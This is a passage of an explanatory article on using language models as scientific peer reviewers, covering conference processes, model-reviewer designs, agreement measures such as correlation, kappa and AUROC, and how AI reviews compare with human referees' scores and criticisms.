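# Language models as reviewers in scientific peer review, and how well they agree with human referees

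## Peer review and how a language model takes part in it

In peer review, independent experts called referees judge a piece of research before a journal or conference decides whether to publish it. They look for mistakes, ask whether the work is new and worth knowing about, and advise whoever makes the decision. Since about 2023, large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) have been able to take in a whole manuscript and write text in the form of a referee's report. A model that does this, alone or inside a larger program, is a model reviewer, and what it writes is an AI review.

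Much of the interest in using language models as reviewers comes from a shortage of referees. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The 2026 round took 17,886 referees, some of whom the conference required to review because they had submitted papers.

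### How a paper gets judged

ICML 2026 is a fair example of the process. Authors submitted full papers by the end of January. The organizers matched each paper with referees, who wrote a little under four reviews per paper on average. Every referee used the same form to summarize the paper, discuss its strengths and weaknesses, and ask the authors a few questions. On the form, referees also scored soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, gave an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

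The authors then wrote a rebuttal, a reply to the reviews. Referees read it, discussed the paper, and added a final justification explaining whether the rebuttal had changed their minds. An area chair, a researcher senior to the referees, read each paper's reviews, ran the discussion and recommended acceptance or rejection. More senior people went over the borderline cases. The authors received decisions by the end of April, and 26.6% of the submissions were accepted.

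A journal follows the same steps at a different pace. An editor picks the referees, normally at least two, reads their reports and decides, often after asking for a revision and sending the new version out again. Papers arrive all year, with no common deadline. In *The Effect of Conference Proceedings on the Scholarly Communication in Computer Science*, Shamir (2010) listed the time that referees and editors have as one of the main differences between journals and conferences. In computer science a conference paper is usually the final publication, as Kim and colleagues note, and it can carry as much prestige as a journal article, so a rushed conference review has consequences for careers.

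Most of what researchers know about AI reviews comes from machine-learning conferences, because their reviews are online. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) uses OpenReview, a website that makes submissions, reviews, scores and decisions public, including those of rejected papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) retrieved records of 13,718 submissions to ICLR 2026, of which 8,366 were rejected. Researchers need the rejected papers to test whether a model can separate good papers from bad ones.

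Journals release much less review data than conferences do. In June 2025, Nature began publishing referees' reports with all newly submitted research papers that it accepts, but it doesn't release reports on papers it rejects (Nature, 2025). In their survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that most datasets come from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and warned that results may not carry over to other sciences. A model that reviews machine-learning papers well could review clinical trials badly, and there is far less public data to test this.

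### The two jobs of a review

A review helps an editor or area chair decide on a paper and helps the authors improve it. In its *Peer reviewer guidance*, the publisher Springer puts the editor's decision first but also wants reports that help authors revise. Even a referee who recommends rejection should explain the major weaknesses, so that the authors can prepare the paper for another journal.

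A review can easily help an author improve a paper without helping an area chair decide whether to accept it, or the reverse. Twenty small, correct complaints help an author who has time to revise, but they are nearly useless to an area chair who needs to know whether the main theorem holds. A bare "2, reject" from a reliable expert helps the area chair but gives the author little to work with. Authors can therefore be right to like AI reviews, but that is not much of a reason to let those reviews influence decisions. Similarly, a model whose scores closely track acceptance might still write comments that are not worth reading.

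Some organizers have deliberately let language models comment on papers but not decide which to accept. The AI reviews at the 2026 AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence contained no scores or recommendations, and AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* left all decisions to people.

### What a model can do in the process

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) sorts a language model's possible roles in peer review by how much authority the model gets, from a private tool for authors to a system that accepts and rejects papers by itself. Conferences have tried several of the roles below full automation.

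The least intrusive way to use a language model in peer review is to have it check papers before submission. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers bound for ICML in January 2026. Each paper took around half an hour, and only its authors saw the feedback. ICLR and NeurIPS, two other large machine-learning conferences, have since offered authors the same tool. But if authors fix the obvious faults first, weak papers look better on the surface, and referees may have to work harder to tell them from strong ones.

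A model can also help a referee read a paper. In ICML's 2026 main track, roughly 60% of reviews fell under rules that banned models. The rules for the rest let referees use a model to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own prose, but not to ask for the paper's strengths and weaknesses. That distinction is hard to maintain, because a referee who asks a model to explain a proof can easily go on to ask whether the proof is right. NeurIPS is comparing three conditions in 2026: no help, open-ended conversation with a model, and conversation with more structured guidance. One worry is that a referee who has a model's draft will spend time checking the draft instead of the paper.

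At ICLR in 2025, the model commented on reviews that referees had already written. Each referee chose whether to act on the comments and still decided the verdict on the paper.

Finally, a model can write a full review. At AAAI, this review was clearly labelled and was added to the human ones. The language-processing conference EMNLP is running a more cautious test in 2026, where authors see the AI reviews only after they have responded to the human ones. Some referees also have a model write their review without telling anyone, regardless of the rules.

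### Inside a model reviewer

The simplest model reviewer consists of one prompt. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez print theirs in full, and it is a good example. They remove anything from the paper's PDF that reveals the conference's decision, then tell the model to act as a referee for ICLR 2026. They also give it ICLR's advice to human referees, which covers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the results support the claims, and how much the work matters. Because ICLR wrote the advice for people, it includes a reminder to set aside enough time for reading.

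The prompt then defines two scales. Ratings run from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept) in steps of two, with 4 just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. Confidence runs from 1 to 5. The last part of the prompt sets the output format, which is a summary, then lists of strengths, weaknesses and questions, then the two numbers, all in labelled fields that a script can parse.

The model reads all of this and writes its review. It lists weaknesses before it gives a rating, but no rule connects the two, so it could list six serious problems and still give an 8. The script stores the rating to compare with the referees' scores, and the weaknesses to compare with their criticisms. A criticism here means one distinct weakness that a review names. Three models each reviewed 300 papers for a total of about $300, or 33 cents a review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean,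 2026) uses nearly the same combination of PDF, conference guidelines and review template. Other developers train a model specifically for reviewing. OpenReviewer, for example, was trained on 79,000 expert reviews.

A single prompt is limited because the model has to cover everything in one pass. Jayaram and colleagues point out that checking difficult mathematics can take more intermediate reasoning than fits in one call to a model. They also found that a model working in a single pass was more likely to accept a complicated claim without testing it.

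*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the AAAI system, which uses staged prompts to assess a submission's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance one at a time, carrying the earlier answers forward. The system then drafts a review, checks the draft against the submission for unsupported statements, and revises it. Google's tool instead divides the submission into groups of pages by theme, uses more computing on the harder groups, and merges the results.

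Code execution lets the model run a short program where it would otherwise have to guess. For example, it can recompute an average from a table or test an inequality on a thousand random numbers. Literature search lets the model find work published after its training cutoff. The model behind the AAAI reviews had a cutoff of September 2024 and reviewed papers in the autumn of 2025, so without search it would have missed a year of related work in a fast-moving field.

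Biswas and colleagues tested these additions by planting errors in published papers and comparing each stage with a single prompt. The stage with literature search identified 53% of the errors about a paper's significance, compared with 26% for the single prompt. The correctness stage, which could run code, identified 69% of correctness errors, compared with 61% for the single prompt, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Neither comparison isolates the tool's effect, because each stage also had its own focused instructions.

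Studies of past papers often can't let the model search the web, because it might look up the decision. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez turned search off for that reason. Such studies may therefore understate how useful a full system with search would be to a conference.

### How to measure agreement and error

Agreement means how closely two reviewers match, in their scores, their accept-or-reject verdicts or their criticisms. Different measures of it can give very different impressions of the same model. Take four invented papers, scored from 0 to 10:

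| Paper | Referees' mean score | Model's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | reject |
| B | 4 | 7 | reject |
| C | 6 | 6 | accept |
| D | 8 | 10 | accept |

*Pearson correlation* measures how closely the two columns of scores follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. To calculate it, we subtract each column's average from its scores, multiply the two differences for each paper, and add up the products, which gives 14. We then divide by the square root of 20 × 14, where 20 and 14 are the two columns' sums of squared differences, to get 0.84. *Spearman correlation* does the same with ranks instead of scores. It is 0.80 here because the model has B and C in the wrong order. If the model had given D an 8 instead of a 10, the Spearman correlation would not have changed, but the Pearson correlation would have fallen to 0.80.

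Pearson and Spearman correlations are often close on real papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports both for 50 ICLR papers. One model's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.62 and a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the referees' mean scores, while another model's correlations were both about zero. The first model's correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.51 when the referees' median scores were used instead of the mean, so small choices by the researchers also affect the results.

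*Absolute score difference* depends on how generous or harsh the model is overall, but neither correlation does. In the example the gaps are 3, 3, 0 and 2 points, for an average of 2. Subtracting two points from every score the model gave halves the average gap to 1 and leaves both correlations unchanged. One kind of measure can also improve while the other worsens. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) covers 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. Instructions to score lower, together with reference material from the past, brought the models' average closest to the referees' average, but the rank correlation was lower.

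Absolute difference is also flawed, because a program that doesn't assess the papers can score as well as the model. In the example, a program that gives every paper a 5 would also be off by 2 points on average.

Any of these numbers should be compared with a *human baseline*, the agreement between one referee and the other referees of the same paper. For example, if three referees give 4, 6 and 8 and the 8 is held out, the other two scores average 5. The held-out referee is 3 points from that average, and a model that gave a 6 is 1 point from it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) applies this method to 504 ICLR papers, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and agreement defined as 1 minus the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and the held-out referees 0.835, which correspond to typical gaps of about 1.2 and 1.7 points on a ten-point scale.

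Doing better on this measure doesn't mean the model judges papers better than a referee does. Human scores are noisy, so a reviewer that stays near the middle of the scale will do well for the same reason the lazy program does. The comparison is at least fair in that it measures the model and the held-out referee against the same average. A study that compares the model with an average of several people, but a referee with just one other person, gives the model an easier target.

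For verdicts, the usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 6 or more counts as "accept". The referees accept C and D and the model accepts B, C and D, so they agree on three of the four papers, or 0.75. Referees who accept half the papers and a model that accepts three quarters of them would agree half the time by chance (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, or (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Correcting for chance matters because conferences reject most papers. At ICML 2026, a program that rejected everything would have matched the outcome 73.4% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

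*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well scores predict acceptance without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The example has four such pairs: C against A, C against B, D against A and D against B. The model ranks all but C against B correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.71 on the ICLR papers, which makes it look considerably worse than the figure of 0.882 for its scores on the same papers.

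*Overlap of criticisms* measures how many criticisms two reviews have in common. In the common method, which Wu and colleagues trace to a 2023 study, a language model extracts the separate criticisms from each review and decides which ones make the same point. If an AI review has five criticisms, a referee's has four, and two match, the overlap is 40% of the model's criticisms, 50% of the referee's, or 29% of the seven distinct points between them. All three are legitimate, so a percentage is hard to interpret without its denominator. A lenient matcher will also find more overlap than a strict one. Overlap alone can't show whether a criticism that no referee made is wrong or is something that every referee missed.

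Papers with known errors can be used to measure how well a reviewer finds mistakes. The *detection rate* is the share of known errors that a review names. If ten papers contain one planted error each and the reviews name six of them, the detection rate is 60%. *False alarms* are criticisms that turn out to be wrong. If those ten reviews contain 50 criticisms and 15 are mistaken, 30% are false alarms. Somebody has to check all 50 to count them, and some studies skip this step. Biswas and colleagues report only the detection rate for their planted-error test.

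That omission matters because a reviewer can raise its detection rate by listing more problems. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance of including the critical one. Ten runs would leave a person with about 100 suspected problems to check, and the critical one would appear once on average. If the runs are independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of them includes it.

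## How far human referees agree with one another

Human referees don't agree with one another very closely, and this affects how closely a model should match them. The clearest evidence comes from conferences that put the same papers through the whole review process twice.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees review the same randomly chosen papers, about 10% of the 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment as program chairs, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the referees between the committees at random, and the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered the same expertise. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

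Of the 166 papers that finished the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They split on the other 43, or 25.9%. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted 25% and Lawrence 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was around 30%.

Cortes and Lawrence calculate that two committees choosing papers at random would disagree 36% of the time at NeurIPS's typical acceptance rate of 23.5%. Committees that actually reviewed the papers disagreed 26% of the time, which is better than chance but not by much. Cohen's kappa for the 166 papers is 0.33.

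Agreement looks worse among accepted papers. The first committee accepted 43, and the second would have accepted only 22 of those. If NeurIPS had repeated the process with different people, about half of its program would have been different. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by Beygelzimer and colleagues, reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that again about half of the accepted papers would change. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. Random committees with those acceptance rates would have disagreed on 35%, so kappa is 0.34, almost the same as in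 2014. The 23% slightly understates the disagreement, because it counts 118 papers that their authors withdrew from both committees as agreements. Without them, the figure is 26.6%.

Hannah Bast ran a smaller version at the 2018 European Symposium on Algorithms, which she described in *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, a post for Communications of the ACM. Two committees of 12 people each judged the same 51 papers. Their acceptances overlapped by 58%, compared with 24% by chance. The committees agreed most about bad papers. One had 20 clear rejects and the other 17, and neither considered accepting a paper from the other's list. But one committee rejected four of the nine papers that were clear accepts for the other. A very selective conference therefore has to choose among papers that referees can't reliably rank. Beygelzimer and colleagues likewise conclude that NeurIPS would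 become more arbitrary if it were more selective.

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment since 2021. In October 2026, Huang still counted the two NeurIPS experiments as the only direct measurements of how often two committees disagree. Huang tried to estimate this rate by fitting a statistical model to nine years of public ICLR scores and simulating two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend from 2017 to 2025.

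These estimates are probably a bit low. With four referees per paper, Huang's method gives 21.9% for a conference like NeurIPS 2021, where the real figure was 26.6%. One likely reason is that ICLR referees see each other's reviews before they finalize their scores, so some of their agreement comes from discussion, and the method counts this as agreement about quality. Another is that the simulation leaves out the area chairs' unpredictability. Adding it raised the estimate to 25.7%.

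### One referee against another

Single referees agree less than committees do, because a committee pools several opinions and so cancels some of the noise. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), the standard reference for journals, is a meta-analysis of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Most of the studies reported an intraclass correlation, which works like an ordinary correlation but also falls when one referee is consistently harsher than another. The mean reliability was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.40), so about a third of the variation in scores reflected differences between manuscripts that referees agreed on, and the rest was particular to the referee. Studies that reported kappa had a mean of 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21).

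The average of 0.34 may be too high. Larger studies found less agreement, which Bornmann and colleagues take as a sign that small studies were published mostly when they found high agreement. An average that gives larger studies more weight is 0.23. But 0.34 could also be too low, because nine of the 44 coefficients behind it were ordinary correlations, which Bornmann and colleagues squared to combine them with the rest. An ordinary correlation between two referees is arguably already on the right scale, and squaring makes it smaller. I would treat 0.34 as "about a third". Bornmann and colleagues found no clear difference in agreement between the natural, medical and social sciences.

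Grant reviewers can agree even less. Chemistry World's *Experimenting with better ways to assess researchers* describes a 2018 study in which 43 reviewers rated 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. On average, two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different applications.

Reported correlations between human referees at recent conferences range from 0.18 to 0.41. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found a correlation of 0.18 between referees of the same paper at ICLR 2026. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, compared one referee with the mean of the other two on 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions and found a Spearman correlation of only 0.20, even though the mean of two referees is easier to match than a single referee. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review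 Arcade*, report 0.26 for ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences. Guo also cites a figure of 0.41 between two referees at ICLR 2025.

It seems unlikely that ICLR's referees got that much worse in a year. The 2026 and 2027 figures use scores from before the rebuttal, while ICLR's public scores for earlier years are final ones, which referees could change after reading each other's reviews. In Bast's experiment, discussion raised the rank correlation between the two committees from 0.46 to 0.63. Still, Huang cites a measurement in which disagreement at ICLR fell by only 9% to 10% after the rebuttal, so timing may not explain the whole gap. At a minimum, a study should take both its human baseline and the human scores it compares with a model's from the same stage of the process.

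*DeepInstructor* (2026) covers 112,001 pairs of ICLR referees who scored the same paper on a scale with two-point steps. The two referees gave the same score in 34% of pairs, differed by two points in 46%, and differed by four or more in 20%. On about half the papers, the highest and lowest scores were at least four points apart.

### The ceiling on measured agreement

Noise in human scores limits how well any model can appear to do. To calculate this limit, suppose that a referee's score is the sum of the consensus T, which is the average score a very large pool of referees would give the paper, and the referee's own deviation from T. If scores are scaled to have variance 1 and T has variance r, the deviation has variance 1 − r. If deviations are independent, the scores of two referees of the same paper correlate at r, the reliability of one referee.

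Averaging k referees leaves T alone and shrinks the variance of the deviation to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the mean is the share of its variance that comes from T:

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. A perfect scorer, one that always gave T, would have a covariance of r with the referees' mean. Dividing that by the scorer's standard deviation, √r, and the mean's, √(r + (1 − r)/k), gives a correlation of √R, which is the ceiling. One further referee has the same covariance with the mean but a standard deviation of 1, so the expected correlation is √r × √R.

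If the scores of two referees correlate at r = 0.34, the mean of three referees has a reliability R of 1.02/1.68 = 0.61. The ceiling on a model's correlation with that mean is √0.61 = 0.78, and a fourth referee would be expected to correlate with it at 0.45. A model that reaches 0.50 has therefore done slightly better than a typical referee would, though 0.50 may look mediocre. Dividing 0.50 by the ceiling gives 0.64, an estimate of the model's correlation with the consensus itself.

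The answer depends heavily on r:

| Source of r | r | Reliability of three referees' mean | Ceiling | One further referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026, before rebuttal | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| ACL Rolling Review | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Journals, meta-analysis | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| ICLR 2025 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

The NeurIPS experiments provide a check because they measured R directly, as the correlation between two independent committees' mean scores. The correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.586 in 2021, which gives ceilings of 0.74 and 0.77. From the 2021 correlation, Huang calculates that the reliability of one referee is 0.26 if each committee had four referees per paper, or 0.32 if it had three.

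Cortes and Lawrence arrived at a higher estimate. They fitted a model to all the 2014 scores and found that, after correcting for harsh and generous referees, about half of the variance in scores was shared between referees and half was subjective. They say this fits the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But that share describes single referees, and with three referees per committee the correlation should have been 0.75. Discussion within each committee could explain the difference, since it makes the scores from one committee more similar without bringing the two committees closer together.

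The ceiling rests on several assumptions:

- Referees' deviations are independent. If most referees are too easily impressed by fluent prose, that bias becomes part of T, and a model can get closer to the ceiling by sharing it.
- Referees are interchangeable. In practice some know the subject far better than others, so a model could beat the average referee and still be much worse than the right specialist.
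- The papers are as varied as the ones used to estimate r. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.21 among accepted papers, whose quality presumably varies less. (They found 0.41 among rejected papers, but only 26 of those had more than one review.)
- The model has no access to these particular referees' opinions. A model that saw a paper's public reviews in training could exceed the ceiling.

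The formula also applies only to correlations between scores. It gives no limit for kappa, AUROC or the overlap of criticisms.

### Are human reviews a gold standard?

Hatzel and colleagues treat human reviews as the gold standard, which makes agreement with those reviews one of the main tests of a model reviewer. They argue that surveys of how much people like AI reviews don't show whether the reviews reach the same judgments as referees. Measuring agreement is reasonable if a conference wants to know what its own referees would have said, but it is a much weaker test of whether the model is right about the paper.

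Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly but choose badly. The same problem arises when a paper like *APRES* (2026) compares the disagreement between language models, or between two runs of one model, with the 23% and 25.9% disagreement rates from NeurIPS. Two runs of the same model share any misconceptions the model has, so a low rate of disagreement between them is weak evidence of good judgment.

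Cortes and Lawrence also compared referees' scores for the 2014 papers with the citations those papers received over the next seven years. The correlation was essentially zero (0.05) for accepted papers and 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which lowers the correlation. Still, a model trained to reproduce these scores would be little help in predicting which good papers turn out to be important.

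Disagreement can also be a sign that referees are doing their jobs. Suppose a statistician gives a medical paper a 3 because the analysis is wrong, and a clinician gives it a 7 because the question is important and the patients were well chosen. Both may be correct, and an editor learns more from the pair than from two statisticians who both give it a 3. Bornmann and colleagues cite Bailar, who thought that too much agreement meant an editor had picked redundant referees, and Langfeldt, who argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents more views of what good research is. Baumann and colleagues similarly argue for keeping a range of expert perspectives. In the derivation above, though, anything only the statistician noticed counts as noise.

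NeurIPS's *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* reports that even co-authors disagree about the quality of their own papers, and suggests that there may be no objectively right answer. Referees have to weigh originality against rigor, and a submission's contents don't determine how much each should count.

Another approach is to judge the quality of AI and human reviews directly instead of measuring how well they match. King and Worthington (2026) do this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which lists low agreement among referees as one of peer review's known problems. But in a 2022 experiment at NeurIPS, described in a Peer Review Congress abstract, people's reviews of reviews were about as inconsistent and subjective as reviews of papers. The judges also favored longer reviews, which could help a model that writes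 at length.

Experts also disagree when they judge one criticism at a time. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of experts independently assessed 908 criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.28. The experts rated most of the criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, and they often differed over which ones were wrong. When rating a criticism's significance on a three-option scale, they agreed 60% of the time.

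## Comparing AI reviews with past human reviews of the same papers

The simplest way to evaluate a model reviewer is to give it papers that referees have already reviewed and compare its reviews with theirs. This requires no new referees and no cooperation from a conference. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez produced 900 AI reviews on one laptop in about three days. Many researchers have run such comparisons and report very different levels of agreement, partly because they measure different things.

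### Whether models and referees raise the same points

In an early large comparison, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (posted in 2023, published in 2024), Liang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions. They split each review into separate criticisms and matched those that made the same point. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, GPT-4's criticisms overlapped with the referees' by 30.85% for the Nature-family papers and 39.23% for ICLR, which is very close to the overlap between two referees.

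GPT-4's review resembled a referee's about as much as a second referee's would have. That standard is easy to meet, because two referees' reviews overlap little. A model can also meet it partly by raising complaints that apply to most papers in a field, such as too few datasets.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* repeats the comparison with newer models on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 papers from Nature Communications, a journal that covers all the sciences. GPT-5's reviews included 52% of the weaknesses that human referees raised for ICLR and 33% for Nature Communications. A human referee's review included 27% and 14% of the weaknesses that the other referees of the same paper raised.

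GPT-5 achieved its higher coverage by writing much more. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the referees' reviews, and typically contained 36 distinct concerns, compared with 11. To correct for this difference, the researchers counted the weaknesses that an average referee raised about each paper, then averaged the coverage of every subset of that many weaknesses from the AI review. With this correction, GPT-5's coverage was about the same as the referees'. The correction may be too harsh, since it gives a model's most serious and most trivial points equal weight. But if a conference used the full reviews, people would typically have to read all 36 concerns in each one.

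Across both venues, GPT-5 covered 46% of the concerns classed as essential, compared with 12% of the minor ones.

Hatzel and colleagues found similar coverage in language-processing papers, where GPT-5.4 mentioned 48% of the weaknesses that referees named in accepted papers and 54% in rejected ones. They matched the weaknesses with a language model and didn't check its matches against human annotators. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study by Wei and colleagues in which eight models together still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that referees named.

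There is less evidence from medicine. King and Worthington cite a 2026 study by Rajakumar and colleagues, which compared reviews of 119 articles in BMJ Open and found that human referees raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT.

### Scores and acceptance decisions

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared scores from three companies' models on 300 ICLR 2026 papers. A third of the papers were orals, the few that ICLR selects for a talk, a third were posters, which make up most of the accepted papers, and a third were rejected. The three groups covered similar topics. The median ratings were:

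| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referees (mean per paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but no model's ratings differed to a statistically significant degree between orals and posters. The human referees' ratings differed among orals, posters and rejected papers.

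The study doesn't report AUROC, but we can calculate it by dividing each Mann-Whitney statistic by the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The published statistics match their p-values if the test covered 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, rather than the stated 200 and 100. On that assumption, AUROC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the referees.

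The referees had a large advantage here because area chairs read their scores before deciding, so the scores partly caused the decisions they were used to predict. The referees' figure is also an average of several people's ratings, while each model gave one rating in steps of two and never used 0 or 10. With only four values in use, a model can easily miss a difference of about one point between posters and orals.

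*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compared three models' scores with those of human referees on 50 papers and found that agreement varied widely by model. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the referees' average, compared with 0.13 for Qwen3-VL and about zero for Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. On average, the referees scored accepted papers 1.53 points higher than rejected ones. GPT-5 scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher, and the other two models scored both groups almost the same.

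Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.26 for GPT-5.1, on 60 papers from the same conference. Most of this difference may arise because they compared the model with one referee at a time, and a single referee's score is much noisier than an average. Scores from different referees in their sample correlated at 0.14, so the standard deviation of a four-referee average is √((1 + 3 × 0.14)/4) ≈ 0.60 times that of one referee's scores. The model's covariance with the average is the same as with a single referee, so dividing 0.26 by this ratio gives its correlation with the average, about 0.44. The 95% confidence interval around 0.62, which is based on 50 papers, runs from roughly 0.41 to 0.77, so the two results are compatible.

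Baumann and colleagues' comparison is also more favorable to the model than it first looks. GPT-5.1 agreed with referees at 0.26, while the referees agreed with one another at only 0.14. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with referees at 0.12, about as much as they agreed with each other. The samples are small, though, so I wouldn't rank models on them.

*Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* uses a much larger sample of 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, scored all of them under ten different prompts. With a basic prompt, its ratings were on average 1.46 points higher than the referees' mean and had a rank correlation of 0.377 with it. The researchers then added guidance written for area chairs about being selective, including advice to choose the lower rating when undecided. This cut the average excess to 0.20 points and the typical error from 1.58 points to 0.94,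 but the model became only slightly better at telling which papers the referees preferred, with a rank correlation of 0.387. The highest rank correlation under any prompt was 0.423.

A much simpler model did better than DeepSeek. As a statistical control, the same researchers trained SciBERT, a small language model from 2019, to predict the referees' average score from a paper's text. On papers held out of its training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.607 with the referees' averages. The comparison favors SciBERT, which had thousands of ICLR scores to learn from while DeepSeek had none. But SciBERT can't explain what is wrong with a proof or an experiment, so matching referees' scores this well is weak evidence that a reviewer has understood the paper.

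### Why staying near the average looks like accuracy

In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the referees' average than a held-out referee did (0.882 against 0.835), but its AUROC for predicting acceptance was only 0.71.

A little algebra shows how both can be true. As in the calculation of the ceiling, let the consensus have variance r and each referee's own deviation 1 − r. We compare a held-out referee with the average of k others. The referee's deviation and the noise left in the average both add to the gap, so its variance is

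(1 − r) + (1 − r)/k

Now take a program that gives every paper the conference's average score. It has no deviation of its own, but it misses all the real differences between papers, so the variance of its gap is

r + (1 − r)/k

The program is therefore closer than the referee whenever r is below 0.5, and every estimate of r in the table of ceilings above was between 0.18 and 0.41. With r = 0.34 and three other referees, the typical gap is 0.94 standard deviations for the referee and 0.75 for the program that hasn't read anything.

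Claude did more than give every paper the same score, since that would have produced an AUROC of 0.5. But models tend to use a narrow range of scores, which helps them when they are measured by closeness to human scores. We can learn very little from a model beating a referee on closeness unless the study also reports how close a constant score would be.

Hatzel and colleagues compared language models' scores with human reviewers' scores for 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which uses a scale from 1 to 5. A program that always answered 2.5 was off by 0.68 points on average. The best combination of model and prompt was only slightly better, at 0.65. Averaged across the five prompts, every model did worse than the constant answer, with an average error of at least 0.74.

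The error they report for human referees, 0.25, is far lower, but it is probably an underestimate. It includes an error of just 0.04 for rejected papers, which is hard to reconcile with the correlation of only 0.41 between referees' scores on those papers. Most of the rejected papers had one review, so the calculation may have compared some referees with themselves.

Their correlations have the opposite problem, because they compared the model with whichever referee came closest to its score on each paper. If two referees gave 2 and 4, a model score of 2.5 would be compared with the 2, and a model score of 3.5 with the 4. Qwen3.6-35B's correlation averaged 0.28 across prompts, and the correlation between referees was 0.26. The correlation between referees involved no such selection, so these figures don't show that the model agreed with referees as well as they agreed with each other.

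### Where to draw the line for acceptance

Verdicts depend on the threshold for acceptance as well as on the scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to rate ICLR 2025 submissions from 1 to 10 based on their titles and abstracts. They counted a score of 6 or more as "accept" for both the model and the referees.

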